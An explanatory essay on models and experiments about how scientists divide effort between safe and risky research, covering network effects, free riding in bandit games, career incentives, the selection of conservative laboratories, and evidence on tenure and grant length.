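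The methods differ so little that the better one succeeds fewer than 500 times in about 46 per cent of batches. In a complete network, a few bad batches can turn everyone against the better method, and then nobody will produce the evidence that would change their minds. In a sparser network, some agents do not see those bad results and keep using the better method, which is why Zollman's less connected communities were right more often.

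Such communities need what he later called transient diversity, a variety of methods that lasts long enough to test them and then gives way to agreement. Limited communication can produce it. So can stubbornness, because agents with strong initial beliefs do not give up a method after one bad result. But Zollman found that stubborn agents with few links learn so slowly that they may as well never agree.

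Zollman's historical case is peptic ulcers. Bacteriologists first blamed bacteria in 1875, and the rival acid theory appeared at almost the same time. Some evidence supported each theory for the next 80 years. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist, E. D. Palmer, examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach. He concluded that earlier observers had seen contamination, and most researchers dropped the bacterial hypothesis.

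Palmer had used a stain that does not show *Helicobacter pylori* well. A silver stain that would have worked better already existed, but people used it mainly for nerve tissue. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall had trouble persuading colleagues who still accepted Palmer's conclusion. Marshall eventually drank a solution of the bacteria, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. He and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

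The researchers who followed Palmer had to weigh a large, careful study against scattered reports, so it is hard to blame any of them individually. Zollman argues that the community would have been better off if fewer researchers had heard of the study, or if more of them had been too stubborn to believe its findings.

The case fits his model of shared evidence better than free riding. Researchers stopped looking for bacteria because they thought there were none, and there is no sign that they were waiting for someone else to look. Free riding might have added to the problem, since anyone who doubted Palmer's study would have had to spend their own time checking it. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, kept exploring. He treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958, apparently with success, but the authorities eventually fined him. His colleagues could hardly free ride on his results, because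 he could not get them published.

The difference matters for the remedy. If the trouble is that one misleading result reaches everybody, it may help to slow its spread. Less communication would also reduce free riding, but at a price. In the simplified version, scientists who share results in groups of three explore 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent in groups of eight, yet their average payoff is lower, at 0.833 instead of 0.86. They explore more because they have less help. (This leaves out the other benefit of sparse communication, since everyone in the example has already seen the misleading batch.)

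Withholding results can even be a form of free riding. Wu and O'Connor describe a model by Wu in which a small group, such as industry scientists, reads everyone else's research but shares none of its own. This group tends to reach true beliefs more often than the others. The other scientists have less evidence, so they spend longer testing methods that turn out to be inferior, and the secretive group learns from their tests.

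### When the better method is easier to identify

Rosenstock and colleagues tested how far these network effects depend on the numbers Zollman chose. They ran at least 10,000 simulations of his 2007 model for each combination of settings. With ten agents and batches of 1,000 trials, the cycle's advantage over the complete network was less than 2 percentage points when the better method's chance of success was 0.51. The advantage disappeared at 0.525, where only about 5 per cent of batches make the better method look worse.

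Larger communities also have less to gain from poor communication. With 100 agents and the original chance of 0.501, the complete network found the better method 99.12 per cent of the time and the cycle found it every time. But the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network. Few fields would accept that delay to avoid an error rate below 1 per cent.

They found similar results in Kummerfeld and Zollman's model. They raised the risky method's mean payoff from 1 to as much as 4, and tried a standard deviation of 3 as well as 9. The difference between the cycle and the complete network shrank as the mean rose or the standard deviation fell, at both the low and the high exploration rate. One would expect this from the error rates. With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 9, the average of 50 trials falls below zero about 6 per cent of the time, compared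 with 22 per cent in the original model, and with a mean of 4 it almost never does.

None of this tests the free-rider result directly. Rosenstock and colleagues changed the networks and the payoffs but gave every agent the same exploration rate, either 0.05 or 0.35. They did not test whether an agent would do better by exploring less than its colleagues, so the best rate for an individual might still differ from the best rate for the community when the network no longer matters.

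Their findings do bear on how much harm the gap does, because a community that is rarely misled has little need to explore. Suppose bad luck drives the eight scientists in the simplified version away from the better method only one time in ten, and they must choose their exploration rates without knowing whether it will. The best rate for the community then falls from 5 to 1.6 per cent, and the equilibrium rate from 2 to 0.6 per cent. Scientists still explore less than half as much as they should, but the average loss from this falls from 0.045 to 0.017. So free riding should do the most harm in small fields with noisy data and rival methods of similar quality, which is also where Rosenstock and colleagues found the largest network effects.

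Experiments with people support the more general claim that variety helps on hard problems. Wu and O'Connor describe an experiment by Derex and Boyd in which teams of six built up technologies step by step. Teams whose members could all see each other's innovations failed to reach the most advanced ones, while less connected teams were much more likely to reach them. But an experiment by Mason and Watts found that groups with fewer links generally did worse. These experiments varied who could see whose results, so they bear more on the effects of sharing evidence than on the temptation to let others explore.

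Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies than keeping scientists ignorant of good data. Scientists could still share everything they find, but demand more evidence before giving up on a theory, be more stubborn, or be more willing to explore. This would protect a community from misleading results without slowing its learning nearly as much. But real scientists, unlike simulated ones, decide for themselves how much to explore, and if Kummerfeld and Zollman are right, each will want the others to do the exploring.

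## Does the free-rider problem survive when scientists plan ahead?

The scientists in Kummerfeld and Zollman's simulation explore at a fixed rate and never consider what a test could be worth to them later, so they might under-explore because they are short-sighted. Economists have studied a similar situation with players who plan perfectly, and those players still free ride. In the standard version, planning ahead makes every player explore more, but a group of selfish planners gives up on an uncertain method at the same point as one planner working alone.

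### When to give up on a method

The standard version comes from *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* by Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004). Their examples are health authorities testing a new drug and oil companies exploring a new site. In an earlier draft with the same title, Cripps, Keller and Rady (2003) also mention academics pursuing a common research agenda.

Each of N players divides her time between a safe method and a risky one. The safe method yields s per year. The risky method is either good for everyone or bad for everyone. A bad one never produces anything, while a good one produces successes at random, at an average rate of λ per year of work, and these are worth g per year on average, where g > s. All the players see each other's work and results, and they discount future rewards at rate r. A single success proves the risky method is good, and everyone then uses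 it forever. Without a success, the players gradually lose confidence in it, and after they have spent a combined T years on it, the odds that it is good have been multiplied by e^(−λT).

Let p be the current probability that the risky method is good. A short-sighted player compares s with gp, her expected payoff from the risky method this year, and stops using the method when p falls below s/g. A player who plans ahead continues longer, because a success would also raise her payoff in later years.

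To find out when N cooperating players should stop, imagine that they all use the risky method for one last short spell of length dt. This costs them

N(s − gp) dt

One of them will succeed with probability Nλp dt. A success raises each player's payoff from s to g permanently, which is worth (g − s)/r to each of them today, so the group's expected gain is

Nλp dt × N(g − s)/r

If the spell produces nothing, they go back to the safe method, as they would have done anyway. They should therefore stop at the belief where the cost equals the gain. Writing μ for r/λ and dividing both sides by N dt gives

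s − gp = Np(g − s)/μ

and solving for p gives the stopping belief

p = μs/((μ + N)(g − s) + μs)

Suppose the safe method has a payoff of 1 and a good risky method has a payoff of 2. Suppose also that a good risky method yields one success per ten years of work and the discount rate is 10 per cent a year, so μ is 1. A short-sighted player stops using the risky method when their belief that it is good falls to 1/2, a lone planner stops at 1/3, and ten cooperating players stop at 1/12. The ten should persist much longer than the lone planner because a success would benefit all of them.

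### Why ten colleagues give up as early as one

Each of the ten players now decides for herself. At a belief of 1/12, a player who spends a year on the risky method gives up 1 − 2/12, or 5/6. Her work that year creates an expected gain of 1/12 for each of the ten. The total gain of 10/12 exactly equals what she gives up, but nine-tenths of it goes to her colleagues, so she prefers the safe method.

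The same is true at every belief below 1/3, the point at which her cost and her own gain are both 1/3. The ten also won't all stop at a belief above 1/3, because each would then be in the position of a lone planner and would gain by starting again. So they stop at 1/3, however many there are.

The table compares outcomes when the players start with a belief of 0.4. The row for selfish players shows the equilibrium in which all ten behave alike.

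| | Stopping belief | Total work before giving up | Chance of abandoning a good method | Average payoff per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted player | 1/2 | none | 100% | 1.000 |
| Lone planner | 1/3 | 2.9 years | 75% | 1.025 |
| Ten selfish planners | 1/3 | 2.9 years | 75% | 1.027 |
| Ten cooperating planners | 1/12 | 19.9 years | 14% | 1.247 |

A selfish planner gains almost nothing from having nine colleagues here, although each of them would be willing to test the method if she were alone. The ten do the same total amount of work on it as a lone planner would, but far more slowly. At a belief of 0.4, a lone planner spends all her time on the risky method, while each of the ten spends 1.5 per cent of hers, so the group works at about 15 per cent of one person's full-time rate. If the group did more, each member would prefer to wait for the others' results.

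The gap between selfish and cooperating players remains even when they are more patient. With a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, the lone planner and the ten selfish ones would all keep trying the method until their belief that it is good fell to 1/12, but ten cooperating players would continue until it fell to about 1/100. Starting from a belief of 0.4, the selfish players would abandon a good method 14 per cent of the time, and the cooperating ones 1.5 per cent of the time.

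The players can learn faster by taking turns. Keller and colleagues show that in some equilibria, one player explores while the other waits, and then they swap roles. The more evenly they share the work, the faster they learn. But if they swap only a finite number of times, the player who takes the last turn stops at 1/3, because going further would not get the other player to explore in return.

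If the turns keep getting shorter and there is no last one, the players can get close to 1/12, though still too slowly. A player who skips her turn hurts herself, because her colleagues' confidence doesn't fall to the level at which they would start their own turns. The economist Nicholas Wu (2023), in *Sharing Credit for Joint Research*, sets these equilibria aside as an artefact of treating time as continuous. Scientists also seem unlikely to coordinate on them.

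These results assume that players respond only to the current belief, not to each other's past actions. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (2019) drops that assumption and finds that the outcome can be efficient despite the incentive to free ride, if evidence arrives as a continuous noisy stream or single successes are not very informative. When one success settles the question, as it does here, the improvement is only partial. In the best equilibrium, all ten players work full-time on the risky method until the belief falls to 1/3, then all stop. This would raise the average payoff in the example from 1.027 to 1.091, but the group would still abandon a good method 75 per cent of the time.

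### Exploring to bring others back

A scientist may also explore because her results could persuade colleagues to join in. Bolton and Harris (1999) identified this encouragement effect, along with the free-rider problem, in *Strategic Experimentation*. If her colleagues will explore more in the future, she has a reason to explore now, so that their results arrive sooner.

Keller and colleagues explain why the effect is missing from their game. The effect requires that exploring now makes others more likely to explore later, and that their later exploring is useful to the person who went first. In their game, a failure makes everyone less willing to explore, and a success settles the question, so the first explorer has nothing left to learn from the others.

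Less decisive evidence can meet both conditions. Suppose a bad method also gives a promising result occasionally. A promising result might raise the community's belief that the method is good from 0.3 to 0.5, which could be enough to bring colleagues back. The pioneer would still be unsure, so she would benefit from their further tests. Keller and Rady (2010), in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, analyse this kind of game and find an encouragement effect in every equilibrium where players respond only to the current belief. Bolton and Harris found the same effect in a game where good and bad news arrives continuously. The effect depends on players caring about when they learn, and *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2019) finds only free riding among players who don't discount the future.

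Encouragement usually reduces free riding without overcoming it. Li (2021), in *Strategic Exploration for Innovation*, points out that in Bolton and Harris's game, each player's effort on the risky method falls towards zero as the number of players grows, whenever beliefs are pessimistic enough that a short-sighted player would have stopped. Li proposes a different game, in which players explore new technologies that build on earlier ones instead of testing a single fixed option. In this game, encouragement can outweigh free riding in large teams, but only if the players are patient enough and the possible gains from working together keep growing with team size. The game may fit a young field with many discoveries ahead of it better than a dispute over whether one method works.

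Encouragement can also arise when scientists cannot see everything their colleagues know. Dong adds a better-informed player to the game of Keller and colleagues. If this player keeps working on the risky method, the others infer that she is optimistic and may explore more, which gives her another reason to continue.

Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, study two players who see each other's choices but not each other's results. A player who keeps using the risky method might have had a success, so her persistence makes her colleague more hopeful. She can exploit this by continuing after a failure, hoping her colleague will run the next test.

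For example, suppose that each test costs 1, that a good method succeeds in one test out of ten and then pays 20, and that payoffs one round later count for 90 per cent as much. The players initially think the method is equally likely to be good or bad. If they see each other's results, they give up after 7 failed tests, although 10 would be best for the pair. If the results are private, they never give up before 7, and in equilibria where neither player chooses at random, they run between the best number of tests and twice that number, which here is 10 to 20. Keeping failures private can therefore cure under-exploration, but it can also lead scientists to spend too long on a bad method.

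### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters can test whether people explore less when they can learn from others, even though nobody in a laboratory can solve these games exactly. In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) had 100 people in Sydney play the game of Keller and colleagues in groups of two or three. Each group played six games, each lasting between 32 and 230 seconds. The safe option paid 10 per second. The risky option had an even chance of being good, in which case it paid 2,500 about once every 100 seconds of use.

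In half the groups, the risky option was good for everybody or for nobody, so players could learn from their partners' results. In the other half, each player's risky option was good or bad independently of the others', so players could learn nothing about their own option from their partners. Players in both kinds of group could see what their partners did and earned. With these payoffs, a lone planner should stop trying the risky option when the believed probability that it is good falls to 0.23. Two cooperating players should stop at 0.10 and three at 0.05.

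| | Pairs, shared option | Pairs, separate options | Threes, shared option | Threes, separate options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time exploring, at beliefs where theory predicts free riding | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Share of time exploring, at higher beliefs where everyone should explore | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Share of time with exactly one explorer, before any success | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
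| Average payoff | 1,236 | 1,031 | 1,420 | 981 |

People who could learn from their partners explored much less. They also switched between the options more often, about three times per game in pairs compared with 0.8 when the options were separate. This looks like the turn-taking in the theory. Eye tracking showed that they spent more time looking at their partners' results. They still earned more on average, so free riding reduced the benefit of sharing information but did not eliminate it.

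The behaviour does not match the theory closely. People with a shared option also held back when they thought it was likely to be good, although a selfish planner would then explore regardless of what her partner did. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that these participants may have been trying to free ride but misjudged when to start. In pairs, the difference in exploration between shared and separate options was significantly larger at the beliefs where free riding is advantageous. Groups of three showed no such pattern, so the evidence for calculated free riding is weaker there.

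People also kept exploring when selfish planners would have stopped. In the longest game, after the belief had fallen below 0.23, pairs with a shared option still spent 51 per cent of their time on the risky one. Pairs with separate options spent 66 per cent, though nobody else could benefit from their exploring, so generosity is unlikely to be the main reason. They may have overestimated their chances. Hoelzemann and Klein found no encouragement effect, but the theory predicts none when one success proves that the risky option is good.

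von Essen, Huysentruyt and Miettinen (2020), in *Exploration in Teams and the Encouragement Effect*, designed a simpler game in which encouragement should occur. One of four chests contains a treasure, and if either of two players finds it, both receive its full value. The first player can pay 300 to open a chest. The second player sees what happened and can then pay 200 to open one.

A treasure worth 700 shows how encouragement works. With four chests closed, opening one is worth 700/4, or 175, to the second player, less than the cost of 200. Once the first player has opened an empty chest, opening one of the other three is worth 233, so the second player will do it. The first player can therefore expect 175 from her own search and another 175 from the search it will prompt, for a total of 350, which exceeds her cost of 300. Failure encourages exploration here because it rules out one of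 a known list of possibilities, whereas in the game of Keller and colleagues it casts doubt on the only risky method.

A larger treasure can make the first player explore less. If the treasure is worth 1,000, the second player will open a chest whatever the first player does, because 250 is more than 200. The first player should then keep her 300 and wait. If the treasure is worth 1,400, both players should search.

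The experiment had 430 participants in Denmark, Finland and Norway, who made 13,760 decisions. Some played a comparison game in which every chest contained a quarter of the treasure, so opening one had the same average benefit but gave the second player no information. Participants opened chests 63 per cent of the time in the treasure hunt and 39 per cent in the comparison game.

People are also more willing to contribute after someone else has, even if they learn nothing from it, as happened in the comparison game at medium treasure values. After subtracting this effect, von Essen and colleagues found that an unsuccessful search by the first player made the second player 19 to 25 percentage points more likely to search. This is good evidence that people respond to the information in a colleague's failure.

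The experiment by von Essen and colleagues is weaker evidence that people explore strategically to bring others in. The first players searched more often as the treasure became more valuable, whereas perfect planners would have searched less when it rose from 700 to 1,000. A model in which people make mistakes and care about each other's payoffs fits the results better, although the researchers turned to it after the original predictions had partly failed.

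### A prize for the first success

In the game of Keller and colleagues, the first player to succeed gains no more than the other players, apart from the success itself. The priority rule would give her an extra reward. Wu works out how this changes the game by dividing the total value of a discovery between the discoverer and everyone else.

If one scientist's discovery benefits the others, they have a reason to wait for it, and the group abandons the risky method too early. If the discovery leaves the others worse off than before, they keep working on the method even when it is failing, because they fear someone else will succeed. The group stops at the right time only if the discovery leaves each of the others exactly as well off as she was with the safe method.

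In the example with ten players, a discovery raises their total payoff to 20 a year. Under Wu's rule, the nine losers would keep 1 each and the winner would get 11. At a belief of 1/12, a player would then gain 10/12 from a year of exploring, which equals her cost, so she would stop at the same belief as the cooperating players. If the winner took all 20, a player would keep exploring until her belief fell to 1/21, even after everyone else had stopped. Equal sharing leads to too little exploration, because the explorer bears the whole cost of her work and receives only a tenth of the value.

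A prize's effect on waiting therefore depends on what happens to the scientists who miss it. If a rival perfects a technique, a biologist can use it too, so she may be happy to wait. If the rival solves the structure she is studying, her own work loses much of its value, so waiting is risky. Credit for being first should reduce free riding more in the second case, and could make scientists persist too long.

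Wu's rule works even if scientists cannot see how hard their colleagues are trying, but not if some are much better at the research than others, because a single bonus cannot suit everyone. The rule would also be hard to apply to a published method that anybody can use for free. A funder could instead let the losers keep their gains and pay the winner an extra prize. In the example, a prize worth 9 a year would make a player exploring alone continue to 1/12. But while several players were exploring, each would still have some reason to slow down and leave the work to the others.

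In *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants*, Lampert, Meir and Teodorescu (2025) tested another kind of private reward, an exclusive right to follow up one's own discovery. Groups of four searched a map of hexagons for treasure. About 5 per cent of the hexagons contained treasure, in clusters of three. The first treasure found in a cluster was worth 320, and the other two were worth 80 each. In every round, each player learned her cost of searching, between 5 and 35, and decided whether to search. Everyone saw where others had found treasure, but not where they had failed.

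In 15 of the groups, a player who found the first treasure in a cluster had the sole right to search around it. In another 15, anyone could search there. Another 34 people played alone, for a total of 154 participants. Each played four games of 50 rounds.

| | Protected discoveries | Shared discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of turns spent searching for a first treasure | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Share of turns the finder spent searching, just after a first find | 0.78 | 0.90 |
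| Searches per treasure found | about 7 | 8.4 |

In theory, protection should make people search for first treasures about 20 per cent more often, but the observed increase was about 13 per cent and not statistically significant. Lampert and colleagues attribute the weak response to a known tendency to give rare events too little weight when learning from experience, so that a larger reward has little influence if people seldom receive it. In support of this, people who played alone did not search significantly more when a first treasure was worth 320 than when it was worth 260.

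But with only 15 groups per condition, the result is also compatible with an effect close to the predicted one. A rational player should search for a first treasure at costs up to about 21 with protection and 17.6 without it. The participants' median limits were about 22 and 19. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a private reward fails to encourage exploring.

Protection had a clearer effect on follow-up work. Players who had just found a first treasure searched significantly less when they had protection, probably because nobody could beat them to the other two treasures and they could wait for a round when searching was cheap. Protection also saved effort, since players without it often searched around the same discovery and competed for the two remaining treasures. Players in the protected groups also searched more just after somebody else had found a treasure, although they could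 not free ride on the find. Seeing a colleague succeed seems to have encouraged them.

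## Why can a sensible career strategy favour safe projects?

A scientist can have good reason to avoid a risky project even if she ignores her colleagues' choices and learns nothing from their results. Her career depends mostly on what she publishes, and when a project fails, people elsewhere in her field cannot tell whether she was unlucky or lazy. In *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, Gross and Bergstrom (2024) show how this can lead a whole community to choose safe projects. Caution can also spread without anyone choosing it, if cautious laboratories train more of the next generation.

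### Rewarding results when effort is hidden

Economists use hidden-action models to study contracts between a "principal", such as an employer, and an "agent" whose effort the principal cannot see. Gross and Bergstrom treat the scientific community as the principal and each scientist as an agent. The contract is the community's customs for rewarding research, which determine how much money, prestige and job security a scientist gets for a major paper, a minor paper or no paper.

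The community first sets a reward for every possible result. Each scientist then privately chooses how risky a project to take on and how hard to work. The value of the result depends on chance. The community sees only the result and pays the reward it promised. A scientist's colleagues may know how hard she works, but they have less influence on her career than people who know her only by her publications.

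In the model, scientists find effort unpleasant, but taking risks is not unpleasant in itself. A riskier project is more likely to produce nothing publishable, but what it does produce is more valuable on average. Scientists are risk-averse about their livelihoods, meaning they prefer a guaranteed income to a gamble with the same average. The community can only hand out what the public provides, which depends on how much science the community produces.

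In Gross and Bergstrom's numerical example, risk r and effort e both lie between 0 and 1. A project gives a publishable result with probability e(1 − r), and publishable results are worth r on average. The expected scientific value of a project is therefore

er(1 − r)

which is highest, at 0.25, when e is 1 and r is 0.5. A scientist who receives a reward w has a payoff of

√w − 0.1e²

A scientist whose satisfaction is the square root of her reward is risk-averse, because each extra unit of reward adds less satisfaction than the one before. The public provides rewards equal to the total value of the science.

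If the community could see effort and risk, it would require everyone to choose e = 1 and r = 0.5, and pay them all 0.25 whether they succeeded or not. If effort were hidden, scientists would get this flat salary without working, so none of them would work and the community would soon have nothing to pay them with.

The table compares this ideal with three contracts that do not require anyone to observe effort. Its figures follow from the example's equations.

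| Contract | Risk chosen | Effort chosen | Reward for nothing publishable | Reward for a result worth 1 | Average scientific value | Scientist's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat salary, effort and risk visible | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.40 |
| Reward equal to the result's value | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.222 | 0.24 |
| The contract best for scientists | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.203 | 0.34 |
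| The contract best for science | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.250 | 0.26 |

Paying scientists exactly what their results are worth makes them too cautious, because they accept a lower average income for a better chance of earning anything at all. The community can correct this by paying almost nothing for failures and small results, and a great deal for large ones. Scientists then take the risks that are best for science, but their incomes depend so much on luck that they are worse off than under a contract with more even pay.

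Scientists largely decide among themselves what deserves a job or a prize, so Gross and Bergstrom expect them to settle on the contract that suits them best. Under that contract, the scientists in the example produce about a fifth less science than they could have. The public gets less science but the scientists prefer the arrangement, so whether it is a mistake depends on whose interests matter. An outside planner with different priorities would have trouble imposing another contract, because the planner would still have to ask scientists which discoveries were important.

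### Why not pay for failed projects?

Rewarding honest failures looks like an obvious way to encourage risk. The difficulty is that a scientist works only as hard as the difference between succeeding and failing makes worthwhile. In the example, she chooses

e = (1 − r) × gap / 0.2

up to the maximum of 1, where the gap is the average satisfaction she gets from publishing minus the satisfaction she gets from failing. Under the contract that scientists like best, the gap is about 0.28 and her effort is 0.87. If the community paid more for failures, so that the gap fell by half, her effort on a project of the same risk would fall by half too, to 0.43. With no gap, she would do nothing.

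The community would like to compensate only scientists who fail through bad luck, but it cannot identify them. A scientist who works at full effort on a project with a risk of 0.5 has nothing to publish half the time, and so does one who makes half the effort on a project with no risk. Since a failure can reflect either risk-taking or low effort, a contract that penalises low effort must also penalise risk-taking.

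Hidden risk would do no harm if the community could see how hard scientists worked. It could pay a flat salary for effort, and nobody would have a reason to avoid the more productive, riskier projects. In Musser's *Risky Business* (2026), a magazine article on caution in science, Bergstrom considers what would happen if scientists billed their hours as lawyers do. They might feel secure enough to take more risks, but he thinks most academics, himself included, would hate the supervision.

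The model also helps explain why funders ask for daring proposals but also ask what an applicant's last grant produced. Gross and Bergstrom think this mixed message may be a reasonable compromise for funders who can check only results.

Gross and Bergstrom prove that scientists will be too cautious if effort affects only the chance of getting a publishable result. In a second numerical example, effort also makes publishable results more valuable, and scientists are again too cautious, but Gross and Bergstrom don't prove that this always happens. They also assume that all scientists are alike and that each does a single project, whereas real scientists can protect themselves by running a safe project alongside a risky one. The argument fits individuals and small teams better than space missions or particle accelerators, where everyone can see that a large team is working.

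### How laboratories leave successors

In *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor shows that a field could become more cautious even if no scientist changed her approach. She adapts a simulation by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath in which research groups pass on their methods to their students.

O'Connor starts with 100 laboratories, each equally likely to be conservative or risk-taking. A conservative laboratory succeeds in 80 per cent of rounds and earns 1 unit of credit each time. A risk-taking laboratory earns more from a success, between 2 and 20 units depending on the simulation, but succeeds less often. Its success rate is

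cx² − 0.02, or zero if that is negative

where x is a random number between 0 and 1, and c sets how promising risky work is in general. With c at 0.2, about a third of risk-taking laboratories can never succeed, the average success rate is 5 per cent, and the best possible rate is 18 per cent.

After each round of research, the simulation replaces one laboratory:

1. It picks d laboratories at random and closes the oldest of them.
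2. It picks another d at random, and the one that has earned the most credit so far trains a student who opens a new laboratory.
3. The new laboratory takes the same approach as its parent. A conservative one also inherits the 80 per cent success rate. A risk-taking one inherits its parent's success rate with probability t, and otherwise draws a new rate at random.

O'Connor ran the simulation 1,000 times for each combination of settings, with 1,000 rounds per run. The results partly favour risk, because risk-taking could take over as often as conservatism despite earning less on average. This happened when d was 10, a risky success was worth 10 units, and students of risk-takers always drew a new success rate. At that reward, the average risk-taking laboratory earns about 0.5 units per round, compared with 0.8 for a conservative one.

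Risk-takers do better than would be expected from their average earnings because only the richest laboratory in each sample leaves a successor. At a reward of 10, about 29 per cent of new risk-taking laboratories have a success rate high enough to earn more than 0.8 units per round, and the best can earn 1.8. How badly the others do makes no difference, because even a laboratory that finishes second leaves no successor.

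Tougher competition (a larger d) helped risk-takers further. If a risky success is worth 5 units, only about 5 per cent of risk-taking laboratories can expect to earn more than a conservative one. If half of all laboratories take risks, a random pair includes one of these high earners about 5 per cent of the time, and a group of ten about 23 per cent of the time. This result counts against Kyle Stanford's view that competition for jobs makes science more conservative, though O'Connor warns that her simulation leaves out the short time young scientists have to publish before they need a job. In line with the simulation, one of Bergstrom's students told him, according to Musser, that aggressive gambling made sense because she or he was so likely to lose the academic game.

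### Success that students cannot repeat

The advantage can disappear if scientists who succeed at risky projects have difficulty passing that success on to their students. O'Connor points out that a student of somebody who documents the ecology of salamanders can go on to document salamanders too, but it is much less clear that a student of Einstein could repeat his successes.

With a reward of 7 units and d at 10, conservative laboratories usually took over when t was low, and risk-takers took over more often as t rose. The best risk-taking laboratory in this case earns 1.26 units per round. If its students inherit its success rate, they and their own students earn 1.26 too. If they have to start afresh, they can expect only 0.36, and about four in five of them will have a success rate too low to match a conservative laboratory, whose students can always expect 0.8. A risk-taking lineage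 that starts afresh therefore has to be lucky again in each generation to stay ahead.

In the simulation, each laboratory keeps the approach it began with, and the field changes because some kinds of laboratory leave more successors, much as a species changes when some animals leave more offspring. Nobody compares the two approaches or tries to protect a career, so the trend would continue just as quickly even if every risk-taker loved risk. Persuading scientists to be braver would not be enough if the brave ones left few successors. Larger rewards for risky work can help it spread, but O'Connor notes that it will not spread beyond the original laboratory if that laboratory's students cannot repeat its success.

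She presents the simulation as an account of how science could become conservative, and does not claim that this is what happened. The simulation assumes that conservative success passes perfectly from teacher to student. It also does not let students switch approach, though a student who watched a risky laboratory struggle might well do so.

### Tenure

Neither model includes tenure, so we have to infer its effects. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, tenure would be a promise to keep paying scientists after a failure, which should make them more willing to take risks but also less hard-working. The laboratories in O'Connor's model never change their approach, so tenure could matter only by changing which of them stay open long enough to train students.

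Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, followed 12,611 American academics from five years before tenure to five years after. Publication rates rose steeply until about the year before tenure, then stayed high in laboratory sciences but fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science. A growing share of the papers combined earlier work in unusual ways, but a shrinking share reached the top 5 per cent for citations.

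The rise in unusual work fits Gross and Bergstrom's account better than O'Connor's, because the same people changed what they did. But the evidence is only a correlation, and if job security were the cause, one might expect novelty to jump at tenure, which it did not. The fall in highly cited papers is also hard to reconcile with Gross and Bergstrom's model. Bolder projects in the model fail more often, but the results worth publishing are more valuable, so a larger share of published papers should be highly cited. Lower effort could explain the fall, but in many fields academics kept publishing at nearly the same rate after tenure.

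### Longer grants

A longer grant should help with the problem of hidden effort because it postpones judgement. Suppose a scientist works at full effort on projects with a risk of 0.5. She has a 50 per cent chance of having nothing to publish after one project, but only a 3 per cent chance after five independent projects. If she made a fifth of the effort, her chance of having nothing after five projects would be 59 per cent. Evaluators who wait for five projects can therefore penalise an empty record without doing much harm to hard-working scientists who take risks. This goes beyond Gross and Bergstrom's model, which has only one project, but it follows from the same reasoning.

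Longer grants could help O'Connor's risk-takers for a different reason. Laboratories in her simulation close only because of age, whereas real ones may close when they lose their funding. If every laboratory needed one success to keep its grant, even the best risk-taker in the examples would have a 55 per cent chance of closing after a three-round grant, compared with 25 per cent after a seven-round grant. Fewer than 1 per cent of conservative laboratories would close after three rounds. The danger is plausible because Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, found that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) renewed riskier grants less often.

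Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tested whether longer grants would change scientists' choices. They asked 4,175 American professors to imagine a grant lasting between 2 and 10 years, with the length chosen at random, and to name the two most important changes it would allow. On average, a longer grant did not make professors significantly more likely to choose riskier projects, but it did have an effect among those with tenure. Making a grant about 2.7 times as long increased risk-taking by roughly 10 percentage points more among tenured professors than among the others.

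Scientists without tenure may gain little from a longer grant because their universities will judge them before it ends. But even across the whole sample, realistic changes in the size or length of grants altered the choice of strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points. The scientists were also answering questions about hypothetical grants, so their choices had no consequences for them.

Evidence from real grants is harder to interpret. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. The Howard Hughes group, which included only 73 people according to MIT News, produced more highly cited papers and also more papers with few citations, as one would expect if they took more risks. But Myers and Tham point out that the Howard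 Hughes grants were also larger and less restrictive, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of their longer duration.

None of these studies varied how well evaluators could see effort, which is what a direct test of Gross and Bergstrom's explanation would require.

### Group size and inheritance

Running several projects at once protects a laboratory in the same way as running them one after another. Gross and Bergstrom's reasoning therefore implies that the head of a large group should be willing to take more risks, though a student whose career depends on one of the projects might not. Myers and Tham cite evidence that small teams produce a disproportionate share of disruptive research, which suggests that other effects of size may matter more.

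In O'Connor's simulation, group size would matter through the number of successors. She assumes that laboratories with more credit place more students. *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022) gives reason to qualify this assumption. They studied the careers of 309,654 chemists, physicists and neuroscientists, and counted trainees as surviving in academia if they later trained someone. Trainees from big groups were less likely to survive, as were those whose mentors published more. For physicists in 1990, 61 per cent from small groups survived, compared with 33 per cent from large ones, according to Physics World's *Early career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave*.

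A large group could still leave more successors in total. At those rates, it would need slightly less than twice as many trainees as a small group to produce the same number of survivors. Survivors from large groups also trained more people and earned more citations than those from small ones. So the finding weakens O'Connor's assumption for individual students, but not necessarily for laboratories.

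Students seem to inherit a style of research. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, found that scientists tend to resemble their advisers in how readily they move into new fields. Frequent movers publish fewer papers, but a larger share of their work is highly disruptive. Their share of new scientists fell over the twentieth century in all ten disciplines studied. O'Connor's mechanism could produce such a decline, but so could growing specialisation and teamwork. Lin and colleagues did not test whether frequent movers leave fewer successors.

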